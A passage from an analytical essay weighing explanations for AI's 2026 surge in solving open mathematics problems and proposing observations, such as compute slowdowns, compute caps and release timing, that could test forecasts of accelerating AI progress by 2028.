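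Earlier results support a threshold as the explanation for the timing. About five years ago, AI systems struggled with word problems for schoolchildren. In mid-2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary school students, and then moved on to open research problems. The jump also went beyond problems that can be settled by a single counterexample, which might be unusually easy for a computer to search for. Such problems made up 21% of the October results. In djbinder's data on 300 problems, they made up about a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's over the previous decade.

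The two accounts are compatible. Smoothly rising ability could explain why the solutions began to arrive in 2026, and the removal of human limits could explain why there were so many. Greenblatt's idea still holds in a weaker form. Human learning may well have kept mathematics to a steady pace in the past, but that pace reflected how people did mathematics and gave little indication of how fast AI could do it.

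Researchers could test how much each explanation contributes by giving a fixed set of unsolved problems to models from 2024, 2025 and 2026, with the same computing power and number of attempts. If success rose gradually with general ability, especially on the easier problems, that would support the threshold explanation. If success jumped between models of similar general ability, something more specific must have changed. Varying the number of attempts would show how much of the surge came from trying thousands of problems at once.

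### Observations that could separate the accounts by 2028

A real slowdown in computing would be the most useful observation. In the worked example, growth on a logarithmic scale falls by 28% if algorithms improve independently of computing and by 50% if they slow in proportion to it. If the Epoch index had been rising by 15 points a year, it would then rise by about 11 points a year in the first case and 7.5 in the second. After one year, the gap between these forecasts would be about as large as the uncertainty in a single model's score, and after two years about twice as large. We might therefore learn which forecast is right slightly too late for 2028, unless the slowdown starts early.

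A deliberate limit on the computing that companies use to make AI more capable could provide an earlier test. If some companies accepted such a limit and others didn't, researchers could compare their progress. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition that laws or voluntary agreements could use to set the limit. Companies would need to report how they used all their computing, since they could otherwise relabel the restricted work and continue as before.

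Comparing companies could also help show whether human learning or computing limits progress more. If, among companies with similar growth in computing, progress sped up most where AI took over the largest share of research, human learning was probably the tighter limit. If progress instead followed the amount of computing used for experiments, regardless of how much of the research AI did, the tighter limit was probably computing.

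Unreleased models could reveal the effect of shared targets. Kaplan's charts include three that Anthropic built between August and November 2026, and the latest is well ahead of its best public model. If companies hold models back and release them at regular intervals, the dates when training finished should be less regular than the release dates. Safety testing could produce the same pattern, so companies would also have to disclose why they waited.

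Short bursts of progress will be weak evidence for any of these explanations. In simulations, Epoch AI's method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration 38% of the time when the pace hadn't changed. A reported acceleration should therefore last longer than that, and also appear on tests the method didn't use, before anyone treats it as a sign that AI has begun to speed up its own development.
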